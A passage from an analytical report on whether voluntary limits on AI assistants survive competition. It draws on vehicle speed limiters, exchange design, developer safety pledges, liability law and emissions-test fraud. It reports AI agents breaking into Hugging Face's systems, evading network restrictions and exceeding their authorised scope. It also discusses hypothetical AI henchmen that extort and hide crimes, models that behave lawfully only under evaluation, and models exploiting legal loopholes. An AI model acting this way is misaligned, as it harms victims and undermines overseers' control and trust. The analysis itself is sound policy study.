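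### Why did the makers hold back?

The threat of legislation gives rivals a shared reason for restraint, but each maker would still prefer to sell the fastest model while the others satisfy politicians by keeping to the limit. Whether it breaks the limit depends on how much doing so would raise the chance of legislation.

Suppose a law would cost each maker 30, and releasing a faster model would earn a company 5. If the release made the law 20 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be 6, and the company would hold back. If politicians had turned to other issues and the release made the law only 10 points more likely, the expected loss would be 3, and the company would go ahead. A maker known for speed might earn 8 from the faster model, enough to justify releasing it even while the threat was serious. That may be why Porsche stayed out, although a speed limit would presumably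 have hurt Porsche more than most.

On this account, a voluntary limit can reduce the pressure that keeps it in place, as when BMW's limiter helped ease the push for legislation and left BMW with less reason to keep it. The German makers quietly left the agreement once it had served their purpose, and no law followed. I would not conclude much from this sequence, because years passed between these events and customers' tastes also changed.

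The limits were also cheap to keep and easy to check. Hardly anyone can legally ride at 300 km/h, and a magazine with a radar gun can catch a maker that cheats. Even so, fifteen years is probably not typical. Enthusiasts still write about these agreements because they lasted and because the machines were famous. An understanding that collapsed after six months would have left little trace. (Agreements between rivals can also break competition law, which makes them harder to copy in other industries.)

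### Volvo's limit

Volvo acted without an agreement, so its case is closer to that of a single developer with a capped assistant. *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (Volvo Cars, 2020) announced in May that every new car would have a top speed of 180 km/h. In a statement quoted by InsideEVs, the company said it accepted the limit "even if this means losing potential customers". Fahrenholz recalls in *Bis zu 200 Kilometer E-Reichweite* that powerful rivals were still advertising speeds far above 200 km/h.

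Some customers threatened to cancel their orders over Volvo's speed limiter. Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter* reports that Heico Sportiv, a German company that modifies Volvos, soon began working to remove it. Volvo does not remove the limiter after delivery and exempts only special vehicles such as police cars and ambulances.

Volvo's speed limit was still in place more than five years later. Volvo Cars (2026) gives a top speed of 180 km/h for all three versions of the electric EX60 in its preliminary specifications, and *Here's Volvo's new EX60 $60,000 electric midsize SUV* describes all modern Volvos as having the same limit.

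Volvo's customers seem to lose little time to its 180 km/h speed limit. In July 2020 the company invited twelve journalists to drive 458 km, almost entirely on autobahns, in two versions of the same car, one limited to 180 km/h and the other able to reach 220. Volvo Car Germany's *Absicherung auf 180 km/h Höchstgeschwindigkeit ist „ausschließlich emotionale Diskussion“* (2020) reports that the faster cars arrived four minutes earlier on average and burned 5.2 litres more diesel. They averaged 122.8 km/h, against 120.6 for the limited cars. In the selection model, that difference would make d a little under 2% for somebody who drove only on motorways, before counting the fuel saved.

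Volvo had an interest in the result and says the test was not representative. The journalists drove on weekdays between about nine and two, when traffic kept them well below either limit for most of the trip. On an empty road, a car that held 220 km/h would finish 28 minutes ahead of one that held 180. The test also didn't measure the pleasure of owning a car that can go faster, which some buyers pay for.

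Volvo may also have had fewer such buyers to lose. It had sold only four-cylinder engines since 2013, and Fahrenholz writes that it accepted the loss of wealthy customers who wanted six cylinders. Those who stayed were presumably less interested in speed, and some may have liked the limit, since Volvo has long marketed its cars as safe. The head of Volvo's German business said the limit fitted the brand perfectly. So Volvo's case shows that one company can keep an unpopular limit for years in a competitive market, but not that it could do so if the limit seriously hurt its business.

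Volvo also cited a survey in which 60% of 1,041 German car owners thought a general speed limit made sense, but limiting one brand's cars can't create a general limit.

Other makers now limit the top speeds of a growing number of electric and small cars for a different reason, to save money and battery charge, according to 4troxoi's *120 χλμ./ώρα*, a Greek motoring article. The electric Fiat Panda has a top speed of 132 km/h and the Citroën e-C3 has one of 135 km/h. These limits resemble the ones AI providers set to save computing power, and could disappear if batteries became cheap enough.

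### The race to trade first

Stock exchanges sell trading firms the means to race each other. Suppose a firm has a standing offer to sell a share at $10.00, and public news then makes the share worth $10.02. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so whichever firm is a few millionths of a second faster gets the two cents.

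Economists call this latency arbitrage. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, cite estimates that such races account for about 20% of trading volume. Firms that post offers have to give everyone slightly worse prices to cover their losses in these races. Trading firms also spend heavily on communication links, special hardware and skilled staff, although the news would reach the market almost as quickly without this spending.

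IEX, an American exchange that won regulatory approval in June 2016, tries to slow the race down. It delays incoming messages by 350 millionths of a second, using a long coil of optical fibre. During the delay, IEX can detect price changes elsewhere and update any offers whose owners have asked it to follow the market price, so a fast trader finds the new price instead of the old one. But an offer at a fixed price gets no such help, because its owner's cancellation has to go through the coil too. Budish and colleagues therefore count IEX among the designs that solve only part of the problem.

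A fuller solution is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects all messages that arrive within a very short interval and processes them together, so being a millionth of a second faster no longer helps much. If the firm's cancellation arrives in the same interval as the attempts to buy, the firm keeps its share. If the cancellation comes too late, the buyers outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about $10.02.

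### "Will the market fix the market?"

Budish and colleagues ask in their paper's subtitle whether the market will "fix the market." They conclude that it may not, even though investors would flock to an exchange that ended the race for trading speed.

Their explanation starts with how exchanges make money. American rules let any exchange trade any listed share, and traders can easily search all the exchanges for the best price, so competition has driven the average trading fee down to about $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. But each exchange controls the sale of fast access to its own market. Only Nasdaq, for instance, can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers, and a trader who wants to win speed races there has to pay for it. In 2015, the three main exchange groups earned an estimated $675–790 million from fast data and connections, several times what they earned from trading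 fees.

Suppose each exchange earns 10 a year from selling speed. If a single exchange switches to batch auctions, firms can offer better prices there because they no longer have to allow for lost races. In the model, all trading moves to that exchange. It can charge a fee for the better prices and earns, say, 100 a year, while the others earn nothing. But if a second exchange copies the design, the two compete their fees down to zero, and both have also lost their income from selling speed.

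Each exchange would therefore gain by being the only one to switch, but all would lose if they all switched. This is another prisoner's dilemma, except that here cooperation between the exchanges can sustain the race. At a discount rate of 5%, an income of 10 a year for ever is worth 200 today. An exchange that earned 100 a year for six months before its rivals copied it would give up that 200 for less than 50. It would need a head start of a little over two years to come out ahead.

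In the paper's notation, exchanges can keep the old design if

ρΠ ≤ NF,

where Π is what a lone adopter would earn in each period, ρ is the share of present value that falls before rivals can react, N is the number of fast trading firms, and F is the fee each of them pays the exchange for speed. With the figures above, ρ would have to exceed one tenth for an exchange to switch. Budish and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a ban on imitation for one or two years might be enough in the real market. They call this a "push", as opposed to a rule requiring every exchange to change.

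Events so far fit the theory, though one case is not much of a test. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little market share and little speed revenue to lose, is the only exchange to have proposed a thorough solution. Larger exchanges opposed its 2017 plan. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange later bought the company and withdrew the plan in 2018.

Individual investors have little reason to finance a better exchange, even though they ultimately pay for the race. Latency arbitrage costs them about 0.005% of what they trade, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. Across the world's stock markets that adds up to about $5 billion a year, which matters a great deal to the firms that collect it. Similarly, each message in a landlord's full inbox wastes only a minute, so no landlord will pay to reform the market for assistants.

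However, a batch auction protects the customers who choose it, so it would attract them if someone offered it, whereas a cap on Mara's assistant mainly protects other people.

The exchanges are more useful as a guide to what AI developers might want. When Mara and Jonas both used uncapped assistants, they spent 8 on searching instead of 2. If they pay for each search, some of that money goes to the developers, who then profit from the race, as exchanges do, and would lose money if they ended it together. If Mara and Jonas pay a fixed monthly fee, every extra search costs the developer money. The developers are then more like the motorcycle makers, and a common limit on searching would save them money. How companies charge for assistants could therefore determine whether the industry welcomes or resists a limit.

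### Promises by AI developers

AI developers have also made voluntary promises, and two of the best-known now make allowance for competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

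Anthropic's pledge to pause had lasted 29 months, a short time compared with the vehicle limits. But a pause could drop an AI developer from the leading companies, a much greater loss than the few sales BMW gives up by limiting its cars' speed. A promise to pause also requires almost no sacrifice until it applies, so the time Anthropic kept it is little evidence of how strong it was.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

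A company that promises to hold back only while its rivals do can't lose much by promising, and its rivals have a reason to hold back too. But this condition can also let the least careful company release all the others from their promises. BMW and Mercedes kept their limit for years although Porsche ignored it, but the limit would never have started if they had made it conditional on every carmaker's restraint.

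In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back even though this delayed its work. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that, after another agent evaded network restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a much broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

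Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, in the same week as OpenAI's broader pause. So a leading company can stop for weeks while a competitor continues, which contradicts the strongest version of the competitive argument. The broader pause was only about two weeks old by early October, so it does not show whether a company could stop for years.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. A model that exceeds its authorised scope endangers the company and its customers, whose agent could attack somebody else's computers. The company faced political pressure too, although President Trump was publicly rejecting new restrictions on AI. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Withdrawing an unreliable model is expensive, but few customers would want the company to keep offering it.

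A cap on users' goals would have much less support, because it would hold back a model that was working as intended. Customers would also notice a cap directly, unlike a training pause. Anthropic's change of policy is therefore better evidence about caps than OpenAI's pauses. It shows that even a developer with a strong public commitment to safety may decide that it can't hold back alone. But it concerns a potentially ruinous limit, and a modest cap on how many landlords an assistant may contact would put its developer at much less of a disadvantage.

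### The conditions compared

The vehicle makers had two advantages that developers of capped assistants would lack. Anyone could measure a motorcycle's top speed, but a developer can't easily tell whether a rival's assistant stopped searching because of a cap or because it had no options left to try. The vehicle makers also chose round numbers that stayed meaningful for years, whereas AI developers would have to keep renegotiating a message limit as their models improved.

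The number of rivals seems to matter less than whether the important ones take part. Six companies kept Japan's agreement until it put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, while the motorcycle agreement included makers from both Europe and Japan and lasted even though a small maker stayed out. Users of AI assistants could get around even a limit shared by all the leading American companies if they could switch to a capable model from abroad or run an open one on their own computers.

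| Limit | Rivals | Visibility of a breach | Cost of the limit | Threat of regulation | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japanese cars, 280 horsepower** | Six makers took part, foreign makers did not | High for published figures, lower for real output | Moderate, and rising as foreign cars improved | Official concern about dangerous driving since the 1970s | About 15 years (1989–2004), with earlier breaches |
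| **German cars, 250 km/h** | Several premium makers, without Porsche | High | Low for most drivers, high for the most profitable models | Serious in 1987, but no general limit followed | Since 1987 on many cars, abandoned or optional on the fastest |
| **Motorcycles, 300 km/h** | European and Japanese makers | High | Low, and it ended an expensive race | Rumours of laws and import bans | Since 2000, with exceptions |
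| **Volvo, 180 km/h** | Volvo alone | High | About 4 minutes in 458 km in Volvo's own test | Public debate about autobahn limits | Since 2020, still present in January 2026 |
| **IEX's trading delay** | 12 exchanges, with three groups owning the eight largest | High, because the rules are public | Low for investors, high for fast traders | Regulators allowed it but did not require it | Since 2016 as an exchange |
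| **Anthropic's pledge to pause** | A handful of leading developers | Low for training, higher for releases | Potentially very high | Uncertain | 29 months (2023–2026) |
| **OpenAI's pauses** | A handful of leading developers | Low for training, higher for releases | High, in lost training time and a shelved model | A Senate inquiry, but opposition from the president | Two weeks in August; the September pause is too recent to judge |

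## Does law enforcement shield law-following assistants from the same pressure?

Users also lose something when an assistant refuses to break the law. Mara's capped assistant misses the better flat, and a law-following one would miss it too if securing it took a forged payslip. *Law-Following AI* calls every such constraint "a tax on the principal's goals", where the principal is the person the assistant works for. If law-following assistants do less for their customers, developers have less reason to build them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect a "healthy demand" for AI henchmen unless the law prevents or discourages their use.

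They don't claim that most people want a criminal for an assistant. Most would be horrified to learn that theirs had seriously harmed someone on their behalf, though many might not mind if it cut a few legal corners. Criminals would have extra reasons to prefer AI henchmen to human accomplices. An AI henchman can't betray its user for a lighter sentence, its memory may be erasable, and it doesn't act on impulse. It might also hide its crimes from its user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

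So far this is the same as the argument against caps. But Mara could lose the flat, be fined or get a criminal record over a forged payslip, whereas nobody punishes her for using an uncapped assistant.

### When does breaking the law pay?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In its simplest form, someone who cares only about money breaks the law when the gain G exceeds the expected sanction, which is the probability p of being caught and punished multiplied by the penalty F:

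G > p × F.

An AI henchman makes the same calculation on its user's behalf.

Suppose a violation is worth 1,000 euros to a user and the penalty is 20,000. If the chance of punishment is 3%, the expected penalty is 600 euros and the user gains 400 on average. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 2,000 and the user loses 1,000 on average. The user breaks even at 5%, or at about 4.8% if she also has to give back the 1,000 when she is caught.

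Now suppose a cap stops her from lawfully gaining 1,000 euros. Removing the cap gives her the full 1,000, however good the police are.

To compare the two pressures, suppose a firm has a hundred chances a year to gain 1,000 by breaking the law. The chance of punishment is 3% in ten of them and 10% in the other ninety. A second firm has a hundred lawful tasks, and a cap costs it 1,000 on each.

| Change of assistant | Average effect on the firm's yearly result |
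|---|---|
| **From capped to uncapped, on the lawful tasks** | +100,000 |
| **From law-following to one that takes every illegal chance** | −86,000 |
| **From law-following to a henchman that judges every risk correctly** | +4,000 |
| **From law-following to a henchman that mistakes five of the risky chances for safe ones** | −1,000 |

On these figures, enforcement removes 96% of the firm's potential gain from giving up law-following, but none of its potential gain from giving up a cap.

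The remaining 4% is hard to eliminate. A henchman that judges risks correctly can always do what a law-following assistant would have done, so on average its user does at least as well. More police and heavier fines would reduce the number of profitable violations from ten to five or to one, which would shrink the henchman's advantage but never put the law-following assistant ahead.

A law-following assistant can have an advantage when a henchman makes mistakes, as the last row shows. A user who can't check a henchman's judgement may sensibly prefer an assistant that never risks breaking the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, likewise suggests that users and developers may prefer law-abiding systems because these reduce their risk of liability. Capped assistants have no comparable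 source of demand. However, this demand for law-following assistants will weaken if assistants get better at estimating which violations are safe.

### Lawful conduct without a law-following design

The careful henchman and the law-following assistant act the same way in the ninety well-policed cases and differ only in the ten where punishment is unlikely. Enforcement can therefore make assistants behave lawfully where punishment is likely, without making them law-following.

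*Law-Following AI* connects this with an old debate in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him. A henchman resembles this bad man. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart contrasted the bad man's attitude with what he called the internal point of view, in which people accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct, whether or not they think it morally right. Developers can try to build assistants that act as if they took the internal point of view, without settling whether AI systems have attitudes at all.

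Most human employees are somewhere in between. A bookkeeper may refuse to falsify the accounts because it is wrong, or because she could go to prison. If her firm replaces her with an AI henchman, neither reason applies, and only the risk to the firm discourages the fraud. Legislatures set today's penalties for a population in which many people would obey the law anyway, so those penalties may deter less when henchmen do the work.

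A buyer or a regulator would also struggle to tell the designs apart. Any test in which the assistant can tell that someone is watching belongs with the ninety cases. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to act lawfully during evaluations but behaves differently once oversight weakens. She points to experiments in which models recognised they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. She worries that legal rules for AI agents could reward the appearance of lawfulness.

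Hernandez Delgado describes a technical failure that customers might welcome. If a firm bought a certified law-following assistant that actually took the ten safe chances, it would get the 4,000 and a good excuse. This resembles Ao and Wu's result that buyers of a moral AI would prefer one whose restriction occasionally fails, as long as partners can't tell when.

### Who is liable for what an assistant does?

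Becker's condition assumes that whoever gains from a violation also bears the penalty. An assistant can't pay a fine with its own money or go to prison, so the penalty has to fall on the user, the deployer (the business that offers the assistant to its customers) or the developer.

If Mara tells her assistant to forge a payslip, she is as responsible as if she had done it herself. If she only asks it to find her a flat and it decides to forge the payslip, her liability is less clear, because many offences require intent or knowledge and she had neither. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives the example of a founder who leaves a start-up's work to AI agents. One collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of use. Another borrows ideas from patents, and a third writes glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. Employers are normally liable for wrongs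 that their employees commit at work, but this rule requires an employee who can legally commit a wrong. AI agents are not legal persons, and Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold the founder liable in the same way.

Businesses that offer assistants to the public have had less success avoiding responsibility. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the case as an example of software quoting a price that its owner did not want to offer.

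California has since addressed the airline's argument with AB 316, a law in force since January 2026. Under it, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was more to blame, so the law leaves open whether the developer, the modifier or the user should pay.

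Developers may be liable for selling a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of this kind against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the parties later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so a landlord who lost rent because of a forged payslip would have to rely on other law.

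Two American statutes passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, come closer to the idea of a crime committed by an AI. Both refer to models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did the same. Kolt and colleagues see this as some support for law-following design. But these laws are aimed at catastrophes and mainly concern developers' safety plans and reports, and they don't specify whom the victim of an ordinary fraud can sue.

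If developers had to pay the sanctions, the market for henchmen might survive because developers could pass the expected sanction on to users. In the example with a 3% chance of punishment, the user gains 1,000 and the expected sanction is 600. A developer that bears the sanction can add 600 to the price, and the user is still 400 better off. An advertised surcharge for crime would give prosecutors evidence, but a higher price for a "more flexible" assistant would not look suspicious. Moving the liability to developers therefore reduces violations only if it also raises the expected sanction. It probably would, because a large developer is easier to find than its users and has more to lose.

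Kolt and colleagues point out that some AI developers, such as Microsoft, have promised to defend customers against certain claims arising from what their AI systems do. Because these developers bear part of the legal risk, they have a strong reason to sell law-abiding assistants, though their customers have less reason to care whether the assistants follow the law.

### Where liability fails

*Law-Following AI* accepts that after-the-fact penalties can deter people from developing and using henchmen in many settings, but doubts that they are enough when the stakes are high. Each weakness it identifies in them changes a term in Becker's condition.

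**Undetected acts.** A forgery isn't penalized if nobody notices it, and a landlord who receives four hundred applications is unlikely to ring every employer to check. Victims may also be unable to prove that a particular assistant caused their loss, which lowers p too.

Committing many violations can make the outcome more predictable for a firm or much worse, depending on whether one discovery exposes the rest. Suppose a firm's agents commit a hundred violations, each with an independent 3% chance of discovery. The firm gains 40,000 euros on average after penalties, and because the risk is spread over many cases, it can count on a result near the average more confidently than someone who breaks the law once. But investigators have a 95% chance of discovering at least one violation. If the first discovery leads them to the other ninety-nine, the firm faces an expected penalty of about 1.9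 million euros for a gain of 100,000.

Enforcement therefore depends heavily on records. An assistant that runs on its provider's computers can leave logs that connect every violation to one customer. If the assistant runs on the customer's own computer and erases its memory, investigators are left with a hundred small crimes and no logs to connect them.

*Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical criminal group whose AI agent joins an online chat about cryptocurrencies under a false name. The agent finds a sixteen-year-old who has just made a large profit and extorts $90,000 from him by threatening to send fake pornography of him to his family and classmates. It then moves the money through a service that hides where it came from. The boy knows he is the victim of a crime but doesn't know whom to accuse.

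Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about controlling agents through ordinary software. Much online commerce runs through APIs, which let one company's programs make requests to another's. Whoever runs an API can demand identification, limit what a program may do and cut it off. Desai and Riedl think such controls may in some ways restrain an AI agent better than the law restrains a human one. These controls seem well suited to banks and booking systems, but they are less help against an agent that uses an ordinary web browser and passes for a person, as the one in the story does.

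A fine can't take more than the defendant has. If the user in the earlier example owns only 5,000 euros, the 20,000 euro penalty costs them only 5,000. A 10% chance of punishment then means an expected sanction of 500 euros, so the violation is profitable after all. Prison can deter people without money, but a shell company set up to run the agents can't be imprisoned.

One remedy would be to require each agent to hold its own money. Hernandez Delgado finds a model in Spanish law, where an investment fund is not a legal person but has its own tax number and separate assets, and courts can order it to pay. An AI agent could have a similar fund, from which victims would collect without having to prove which human was at fault. Penalties larger than the fund would add no deterrence, and the fund would deter violations only if losing the money mattered to whoever controls the agent.

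Courts can also take away the gain. They generally let people cancel a contract they signed because of fraud, so a landlord who discovers the forged payslip may be able to end Mara's lease even if she cannot pay damages. *Law-Following AI* suggests that legislatures could write more rules of this kind for agreements and official decisions that henchmen bring about.

The most worrying gap in enforcement is in government. *Law-Following AI* describes an American prison warden who secretly stops a disrespectful prisoner's medicine as punishment, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state itself is immune in this example.

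The example leaves out the official who put the AI in charge of the prison. A court might find a way to hold that official responsible, but the official could say that nobody ordered the cruelty. In Becker's terms, the expected sanction is close to zero, so only the AI's design protects the prisoner.

These weaknesses suggest that enforcement protects some law-following assistants much better than others. A large developer that sells to the public is easy to find and has money and a reputation to lose, so it has good reason to keep its assistants within the law. Someone who strips the restrictions from a freely available model and runs it at home has much less to fear. Several industries offer evidence on a separate question, how far people and firms obey the law when they could profit from breaking it.

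### How much legal doubt is too much?

Competition can also weaken law-following gradually, even if no one sells an assistant built to break the law for its users. It is often unclear whether an action is legal, so a developer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

Suppose one assistant refuses any action that has more than a 10% chance of being illegal, while a rival refuses only above 20%. Both companies can honestly call their assistants law-following. But the rival will fulfill more legally doubtful requests, so the first company has a reason to raise its threshold to 20% or a little beyond. Developers of capped assistants can raise their caps step by step in the same way. Penalties do little to stop companies from loosening their legal thresholds, because courts usually treat a reasonable mistake about an unclear rule far more leniently than a clear crime such as forgery.

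*Law-Following AI* proposes that an assistant act on its prediction of what a court would decide. This would rule out far-fetched readings of the law that suit the user. It wouldn't help with rules that rarely come before a court, including many that bind governments. The prediction would also have to exclude any influence the assistant could have on the outcome, since an assistant that expects to win by hiding evidence has not shown that its plan is legal.

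### Loopholes

Even an assistant that always obeys the law has a reason to look for gaps in it. Suppose Mara's city limits each household to twenty applications a month. Her uncapped assistant sends only twenty, but it also sends 380 "expressions of interest", which the law doesn't mention. Then it suggests that her brother register at her address as a separate household, so that it can send another twenty applications.

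*Law-Following AI* lists this among its open problems because law-following assistants will have strong incentives to find lawful routes to their goals, including gaps that legislators would have closed if they had known of them. Better enforcement can make the problem worse by making forgery so risky that a lawful trick becomes the best plan left. A cap weakens the incentive to look for such gaps, because an assistant that has already found Mara an adequate flat has little reason to search the legal definition of a household for one.

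People have always looked for loopholes, but they have had to pay lawyers to find them. If a loophole is worth 1,000 euros to Mara and a lawyer would charge 5,000 to find it, she doesn't hire one. If her assistant can find it for ten euros of computing, she uses it, and so can every other tenant with the same assistant. Many laws may work only because avoiding them has been too expensive for ordinary people.

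Some experimental evidence suggests that models find loopholes without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave language models goals to pursue in simulated settings governed by real past regulations, many with known loopholes. The models rediscovered about 61% of those loopholes. When the researchers closed a loophole, the models adjusted their strategies to fit the new wording. One of the models was Qwen3-30B, which is small by current standards. But because the regulations were historical, its training data may have described some of the loopholes, so we can't infer from the 61% how well it would do against a new law.

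Hernandez Delgado argues that this exposes a weakness in the whole idea of aligning AI to law. An assistant that follows only the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording allows. One that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which requires the contested moral judgement that law was supposed to make unnecessary. I think this goes a little too far, because it takes no contested judgement to see that 380 "expressions of interest" defeat the purpose of a limit of twenty. But many cases are less obvious, and in those a competitive market favours the assistant with the narrower view of the law's purpose.

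### Changing the rules

An uncapped assistant can also try to get the law changed. Lobbying is legal, so it belongs to L, the set of lawful plans, and if it succeeds, L grows. Suppose a rule stops a company from earning an extra million euros a year, and a campaign with a 30% chance of repealing it costs 200,000 euros. The campaign would bring in 300,000 euros on average in the first year alone. An assistant told to maximise the company's profit within the law would recommend it, and could then write the draft bill, the expert reports and a personal letter to each legislator.

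AI agents can already draft legislation and interpret contracts, and Kolt expects them to help shape the laws that govern them. A side constraint such as "obey the law" does not protect against this, because it applies to whatever the law is at the time. Some developers' own rules would hinder it, such as OpenAI's ban on using its models for lobbying, but that ban is voluntary and has the same weaknesses as other voluntary limits.

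Opponents of a change can use assistants too, and cheap help with drafting may be worth more to a tenants' association than to a company that already employs lobbyists. But when a rule costs one company a million euros and saves a million people one euro each, the company has a reason to campaign and each of those people has little. A tenants' association would still have to find people willing to instruct the assistant.

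### Can courts and legislatures keep up?

The usual reply is that legal systems have dealt with clever lawyers for centuries. Courts can interpret a rule according to its purpose, and legislatures can amend it. Many countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities cancel the benefit of a scheme that is formally legal but abusive. Kolt and colleagues count adaptability as one of law's advantages over rules that a company writes for its own models. When a legislature changes the law, law-following assistants have to meet the new standard.

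If Mara's city discovers the trick with expressions of interest, it can rewrite the limit for every assistant at once, but a developer can update a voluntary cap only in its own product.

The difficulty, which Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, is what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which the law responds to a new technology too late to be effective. People can cause this problem without AI. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that stayed just below the limit, and the government took a year to tighten the rule.

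If a legislature needs a year to close a loophole and assistants need a week to find the next one, the rule works for one week a year. This example exaggerates the problem, because the best loopholes tend to be found first and each later one is probably worth less. Legislators can also have AI models search a draft for gaps before they pass it. But they have to publish the final text, while people looking for ways around it can keep what they find secret until they use it. And legislatures in most democracies can't punish people for something that was legal when they did it, so whoever finds a loophole first usually keeps the gain.

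Broad standards can cover new behavior sooner than detailed rules. The city could forbid tenants to "contact landlords excessively" and leave the details to judges. That would cover the expressions of interest without an amendment. But tenants would no longer know exactly how many messages they may send, so their assistants would have to estimate what a judge would call excessive. Developers would again compete over how much legal doubt an assistant should accept.

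## What happens to compliance when customers gain from rule-breaking?

Car owners in New York State take their cars to a private garage of their choice for emissions tests. An owner whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so she wants a pass even if the car pollutes. The garage wants her to come back for her next service, but the law requires it to fail a polluting car, and the state can take away its licence if it doesn't. In theory, the garage obeys if the expected sanction exceeds what it gains by cheating. Emissions tests show how well sanctions deter cheating when customers can switch to a more lenient garage.

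### Twenty-eight million emissions tests

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 New York garages and other licensed facilities carried out from 2007 to 2010. For each test, the inspector reads engine faults from the car's computer. A dishonest mechanic can erase the faults beforehand or connect the equipment to a clean car of the same make and model.

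The state sets the price of a test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere), so garages can't attract customers by charging less. They earn far more from repairs. One estimate put the yearly cost of servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee at over $2,200, and about half of such a bill is typically gross profit.

To measure competition, the researchers counted the other test facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks. The average facility had 1.6 such neighbours. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Each additional neighbour was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise is equivalent to slightly more than one in every hundred failures becoming a pass. The first neighbour had roughly three times the average effect, and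 pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

Honest garages lost customers, as drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Of the garages with no other garages nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with neighbours. The difference at the lenient end was too small to be statistically significant.

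### Did competition cause the leniency?

Garages cluster in busy places, where cars and their owners may differ from those elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where, if cheating was the explanation, competition should make no difference.

The most convincing comparison uses a rule that changed with model year 2001. After a mechanic erases a car's stored faults, some of its self-checks show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. Inspectors could accept two incomplete checks on a car from 2000 or earlier but only one on a newer car, which made it harder to pass a newer car by erasing its faults. An extra neighbouring station raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Older cars fail more often, which leaves more room for any effect, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the effect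 to almost disappear in newer cars.

Competition also had no significant effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Garages seem to have bent the rules mainly for customers who might leave.

A third comparison gave a less clear result for the 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, and so had no customers to lose. These facilities were not more lenient where they had more neighbours. Their pass rates were lower there, which suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the adjustments did not remove. Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove causation, because garages choose where to open. They also infer the cheating from pass rates and did not catch any particular garage cheating.

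By one estimate, at least 39,000 more car tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of the failures recorded. Earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If even the lower figure applied here, nearby rivals would account for only about 8% of the wrongful passes. The rest would have other causes, including competition from garages further away and the wish to keep regular customers happy.

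New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each additional neighbour raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. But new garages with no neighbours were stricter than established ones by almost a point, so on these estimates newcomers were more lenient only when they had five or more neighbours. Most new garages closed within two years, and those that needed customers quickly couldn't offer an introductory discount.

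### Were the garages likely to be caught?

New York enforced the rules with nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010. These audits and consumer complaints led officials to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. About 9,200 of the garages in the data were still open at the end of the period, so roughly one in fifty lost its licence, at least temporarily, that year.

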